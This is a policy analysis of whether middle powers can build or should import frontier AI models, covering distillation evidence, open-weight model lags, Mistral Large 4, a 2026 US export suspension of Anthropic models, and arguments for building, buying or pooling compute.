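Copying a result is easier than achieving it first, partly because a competitor's success shows that it can be done. An academic team built a rival to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its announcement, using a few public details. The rival scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, with roughly half the training compute. R1 came out within weeks of the full version of o1. Epoch speculatively estimates that o1 took ten times as much training compute as R1.

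Even so, Epoch doubted that copying could offset a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a new method on the day it appeared would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs, so they still need to experiment despite copying. The leaders also copy, most easily from developers who publish their methods, as DeepSeek does.

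### Distillation

Epoch considered distillation the most promising of the three approaches. The best-documented example of distillation is the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The scores below are percentages, and MATH and AIME are mathematics tests.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
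| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest distilled model scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH, but less than half as high on GPQA and little more than a third as high on AIME. Epoch estimated that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. It distrusted these estimates because they differed so much, and looked for broader evidence. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text, although distillation was only part of its training. Epoch concluded, with little confidence, that distillation could narrow a tenfold gap by "several times" but not close it.

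DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen models on R1's written answers, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains. Epoch also wrote, incorrectly, that DeepSeek had trained them on R1's probabilities for every possible next token, which outside users of a closed model usually can't see. The correction makes the example more relevant to followers, because anyone who can read a model's reasoning can use the same method. Many leading developers now hide their models' full reasoning for this reason.

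Reinforcement learning also limits how much a laboratory can gain from distillation, because a model has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes most of the computation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that another model's answers can't replace those attempts. A laboratory that distils therefore still needs its own chips.

Lambert wrote that article in response to an accusation from Anthropic. In February 2026, the company said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only 150,000. Lambert thought DeepSeek's use was too small to matter. He estimated that the other two had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens,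 enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he did not consider distillation crucial to Chinese labs' results.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, about 80 times the total Lambert had dismissed.

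That month the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a stronger claim in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). They accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the "core" of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of data taken from American models. Their list of the models DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1 is weak evidence for this, because most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. Those models may have contributed to later versions, but not to the original V3 and R1 that started the debate.

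China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). A Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), quotes a US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

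Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle the dispute. The US agencies said Moonshot had trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In July, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had said that evidence of distillation was lacking. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thought Fable 5 had appeared too late to affect K3. Anthropic's counts of exchanges with its models are good evidence that the companies harvested answers on a large scale, though Anthropic competes with them and favours export controls. But these counts can't show how much worse a model would have been without the exchanges.

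Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a field where American laboratories are far ahead, such as research-level physics. If those laboratories restricted access to their models, a follower would lose that help and have to create its own examples. Anthropic has already kept some of its strongest models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, from the general public, and said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil them. By October its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could get by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

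Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that Chinese progress wouldn't slow greatly without distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects a temporary setback, but a worse one for independent laboratories, since large technology companies have their own data. Most start-ups in middle powers would be in the same position as the independent laboratories.

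They are also less free to distil. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so a European laboratory that respects them can't do what the US government accuses Chinese companies of doing. It can train on the outputs of open models instead. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, a Western laboratory that used data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. But this route depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish models that are close to the frontier.

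### How far the argument applies to middle powers

Even with tenfold gaps in spending, the sums at the lower end are modest. MiniMax's $141 million is about 12% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget and less than 1% of the EU's planned €20 billion gigafactory fund. A mid-sized state could pay for R&D compute on that scale, but it would also need to pay staff and find a team able to use the chips well. The full cost of MiniMax's results may also be higher than its budget, because other companies paid to develop the models it allegedly distilled.

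The state would also have to keep increasing its budget. Suppose costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and the leaders' spending on training grows 2.4-fold a year, the trend that Cottier and colleagues measured up to 2024. The leaders' effective resources would then grow almost tenfold a year, so a follower with a tenth of their budget would be about a year behind, provided its own spending grew as fast. If its budget stayed flat, the tenfold gap in spending would become 24-fold after a year. On this rough calculation, a middle power could stay about a year behind the frontier, or somewhat closer with the help of copying and distillation, but only if it more than doubled its spending every year.

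American allies have one advantage over China: they can buy the best chips. Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, though they could rent them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Epoch is pessimistic about the next two or three years partly because China has difficulty getting chips, a problem France and Japan don't have.

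Not every middle power can count on this access. A US rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires licences for AI chip sales to five more countries, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese customers from remotely using data centres in those countries, but local developers will depend on the same licences.

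Being allowed to buy chips also doesn't mean a country has them. According to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by the online journal Just Security, the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%. That leaves about 12% for all other countries combined.

A laboratory with little compute might still make a breakthrough large enough to outweigh these disadvantages. Epoch AI doesn't rule this out and admits that its evidence is limited, but its example of a large enough breakthrough, the reasoning model, came from OpenAI. A small laboratory would also have trouble keeping its lead, especially if it published its methods. SemiAnalysis expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's improvements almost immediately. Epoch adds that the leading companies can use their best models to speed up their research, which could widen the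 gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

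## The argument in 2026 over building frontier models or using others'

### How close the followers have stayed

Since R1, the best open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's preview of o1, released in September 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

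The lag then grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Tests of particular skills often show longer lags. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The table adds two estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight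 models*.

| Measure | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
| General index, average since January | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | 7 months |

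The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found that the gap on Artificial Analysis's main index had shrunk steadily since mid-2024, and a straight-line trend projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. But his average of the gaps on 18 separate benchmarks stayed just under five months throughout. On the projected date, Raschka counted a gap of 93 days on a related index. Timing matters too, since a study done just after a strong open release will find a shorter lag than one done just before. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

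These lags count against Amodei's forecast that few companies would keep up in reasoning models. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave 54 points each to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a model from Xiaomi, and 52 to DeepSeek's new V4 Pro, compared with 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 is even stronger evidence against the forecast. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert called it the closest that open models had come to the frontier since R1. He wrote that DeepSeek had got close by turning to reasoning models quickly, whereas Moonshot scaled up known methods with "far, far fewer resources" than its American rivals. Amodei had expected the richest companies to win when competition depended on scaling.

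He was probably right that following would stop being cheap. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, about four times as many as V3.

With V4, DeepSeek ranked third among developers of open models in April. This helped middle powers in one respect, because the supply of strong free models no longer depended on a single company. But all three leading companies were Chinese. Amodei's forecast was wrong about companies, but a similar forecast about countries would have been right, since no laboratory outside the United States and China has caught up.

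### Mistral's attempt

Mistral Large 4 is the strongest model from a middle power. Mistral released a preview on 6 October 2026 and the weights at the end of the month. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. That is nearly 6 million chip-hours, about twice V3's total, on much newer chips. A European company could therefore afford a final training run like DeepSeek's, as the optimists of 2025 had said. Mistral also had a science team of about 300 people by then.

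The model was a large improvement for Mistral but did not reach the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives it 26 points, compared with 5 for the company's Medium 3.5. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, places it tenth of 23 models, ahead of other Western open models at the time but behind the leading Chinese ones. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, earlier reported a score of 38 for the preview, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, and the preview now scores 25.

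Large 4 does best in coding. On an index of coding agents, it scored 48%, level with GLM-5.3, while using 47% fewer tokens per task. In a blind comparison that Mistral published, graders preferred Large 4's code to that of three leading Chinese models, but chose Claude Opus 5.5 over Large 4 on 78% of prompts. The model is weak in science, where it scored 13 out of 100 in Raschka's breakdown of the general index, compared with about 41 in knowledge work.

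Investors valued Mistral at €21 billion in September. By comparison, American technology companies announced more than $300 billion of AI investment in a single year, and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year. That is faster than the leaders' training costs grew up to 2024, but from a much smaller base.

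### How access became an issue

In 2025 the debate was mostly about what a frontier model cost. In 2026 foreign customers also had to ask whether they could count on buying one. In April, Anthropic decided on its own to release Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at hacking.

On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer but kept its older models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood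 that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Late in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The suspension lasted 18 days, according to *造，还是投降？* (虎嗅网, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

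In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Some Europeans remember that day as the one when Washington cut Europe off. Caudron describes it that way in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, and notes that *Europe 2031*, a widely read scenario of European decline, had appeared the day before. The order was short and did not single out Europe, but a European bank or hospital that relied on Fable 5 would still have lost it. By October, Mistral was pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

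### The case for building

Mistral's Arthur Mensch argued for a European frontier model in "Build or surrender", an essay he posted on 15 October. He called leaving such models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He thinks Europe made the same mistake when it left internet platforms to American companies, and it now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. He expects AI to be worse because, unlike the internet's basic protocols, a closed model has an owner who can raise its price, restrict its uses or withdraw a version.

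Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, argues that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. A salary paid in Berlin mostly stays in Germany, while a payment for an American model leaves Europe. If the same shift happens in other professions, the sums leaving Europe could become very large.

Both men would profit from the policy they recommend. The €260 billion also covers all cloud services and software, most of which a European model wouldn't replace. Their case depends, too, on whether customers would buy European. If Large 4 is months behind, a company in a competitive market may prefer to pay an American supplier, and the money will still leave Europe. The argument about control avoids this weakness, because a model that Europeans can run themselves has some value even when it is second best.

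Mensch no longer relies much on DeepSeek, which he had called "China's Mistral", in his argument. In 2026 he argues that frontier models are worth their rising cost, and he wants more capital and computing power to build them. DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in how Mistral presents Large 4, where Franzen notes that the company emphasises how few chips the model needed.

### The case for using what others build

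Ursula von der Leyen left both options open in her Paris speech of February 2025. In her September 2026 State of the Union address, she argued that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing the frontier technology itself, in 虎嗅网's paraphrase. Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal-software company Legora, went further. According to KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026), he considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic and thinks Europe should build applications on models it buys.

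Only 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, so persuading the rest to start could well add more to the economy than giving current users a better model. The best model also isn't necessary for many jobs. Mozilla found that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Caudron likewise wants Europe to pursue the most useful models instead of the most powerful ones.

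This position relies on competition among several suppliers to keep prices low, which DeepSeek helped bring about, and doesn't require anyone in Europe to train a model cheaply. Junestrand has an obvious interest in that competition, since Legora buys its models. The June suspension is a problem for this approach but not a fatal one. A company that had designed its software to work with several models could have switched to another supplier's model, or to an older one of Anthropic's, within hours or days, though one that needed Fable 5's particular abilities had no substitute.

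Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, thinks applications alone would give these countries too little protection and that trying to build frontier models is hopeless. In *Import Imperatives*, he argues that small differences in capability may decide who wins in business and in cyber defence, so countries need the best models. He says middle powers can't build these models because they are behind in capital, energy, chips and talent, and the data centres they plan would only match last year's American capacity. He doubts a new method will provide a shortcut, since scale also helps in the search for one.

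Leicht would have governments negotiate long-term agreements with the developers, and he divides the risks of importing into three levels:

- **Overcharging.** Suppliers raise prices or hold back the full version of a model. The remedy is to avoid depending on one supplier, with software that lets a company exchange one model for another.
- **Shortage.** Suppliers divert scarce computing power to customers they consider more important. Buying from data centres in several countries helps, and so does having more of them at home.
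- **A complete cut-off.** Countries can run the most sensitive applications in secure data centres of their own, and keep a fast follower such as Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies.

He would give that fallback only limited support. He worries that a government which has put a few hundred million into a national champion will be slow to admit failure and may force its own companies to use inferior products. He also doubts that fast following will stay affordable if costs keep rising while most of the revenue goes to the companies at the frontier.

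Leicht therefore rejects the popular lesson of DeepSeek, that ingenuity can replace scale, but his fallback still needs a laboratory that can do roughly what DeepSeek did. Large 4 suggests that Mistral can. The agreements are the weaker part of his plan. He calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility, but in June Washington suspended two models over a security worry, apparently without meaning to put pressure on anyone. A contract with Anthropic wouldn't have helped, because the company was obeying its own government. An agreement would have to bind the US government as well to prevent a repeat.

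The economist Cristina Caffarra doubts that any such agreement would last. *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) responds to another of Leicht's essays, which proposes that America build the models and Europe contribute its factories and industrial data. Caffarra argues that the profits from a partnership go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives. A manufacturer that has connected one supplier's model to its designs, prices and correspondence can't easily leave. The supplier can then worsen the terms, and no contract covers every way of doing so. She points out that Europe has been through this with search engines and app stores, whose operators needed European businesses at first and dictated terms to them later.

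Leicht would presumably answer with the exchangeable software he already recommends. That works for a chatbot or a coding tool, but less well for a model that a company has spent years fitting to its own machines. Caffarra also complains that advocates of American imports leave out Chinese open-weight models. Those models are a European buyer's strongest alternative, and they give it some bargaining power even if it never uses them. So her objection depends more on DeepSeek and its successors than Leicht's plan does.

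### The case for pooling resources

A middle power that can't afford a frontier model alone might share the cost with others. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, so countries gain by splitting that cost. Each can then run its own copies of the model and keep control of its data. The article cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. It also notes that Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, six times as many as Mistral used for Large 4.

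The article is also the most explicit of these proposals about DeepSeek, citing it and Mistral as evidence that clever design and focus can produce results comparable to the leaders' for less money. That supports the claim that a consortium could manage with less compute than the American companies, but not that a consortium is the right kind of organisation. DeepSeek was a small company with a single owner who could approve a risky experiment without consulting anyone. A project with several governments would have to agree on sites, budgets and staff while the leading companies kept improving their models. The article acknowledges this problem and calls for faster decisions than earlier joint projects managed.

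Their evidence on talent is weaker than it looks. They write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China, but that count includes people who grew up in Europe or India and now work for American companies. A consortium would have to persuade them to leave.

Governments have a stronger economic case for pooling money to build a frontier model than to build one behind the frontier. Mistral has shown that one company can pay for a model slightly behind the leading Chinese ones, so governments have little reason to form a consortium for that. They would need one to match Anthropic or OpenAI, whose next models may cost billions to train.

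### What free Chinese models do to a domestic laboratory

Shortly before Mensch published his essay, a Mistral customer replaced the company's models with the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers. 虎嗅网 reports that the change halved the customer's costs. Mistral itself also offers GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. The Indian start-up Sarvam had made a similar choice with Token Factory. Bruegel warned in 2025 that a start-up selling only its model would struggle to recover its training costs. Free Chinese models that are stronger than the start-up's own make this harder.

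Mistral's licence for Large 4 lets anyone use the weights commercially, but a company needs a separate licence to sell the model as a service. The restriction protects Mistral's income but also gives cloud companies a reason to offer a Chinese model with fewer conditions.

Depending on a Chinese open model carries a different risk from depending on Claude. Nobody can switch off a copy that runs in Frankfurt, so an order like June's would not have affected it, but later versions might not be released openly. Scientific American suggests that Moonshot gives K3 away to spread it beyond its own computing infrastructure and to compete with closed American systems. Those commercial reasons could change once enough customers rely on the models, a possibility Leicht also raises. Beijing could also decide to restrict releases. European users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those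 models would fall further behind the frontier over time.

Free Chinese models therefore make a domestic laboratory harder to run as a business but more valuable as insurance. Private customers have little reason to pay for that insurance, because each saves money by using the Chinese model and would benefit from the laboratory's survival anyway. This is an argument for public support through purchases or grants, and the laboratory would only have to be about as good as the best free alternative to justify it. But the support has to start before the free models stop coming, because a country that let its laboratory close would have to rebuild the team, and the researchers would probably have gone to work for the companies it was trying not to depend on.
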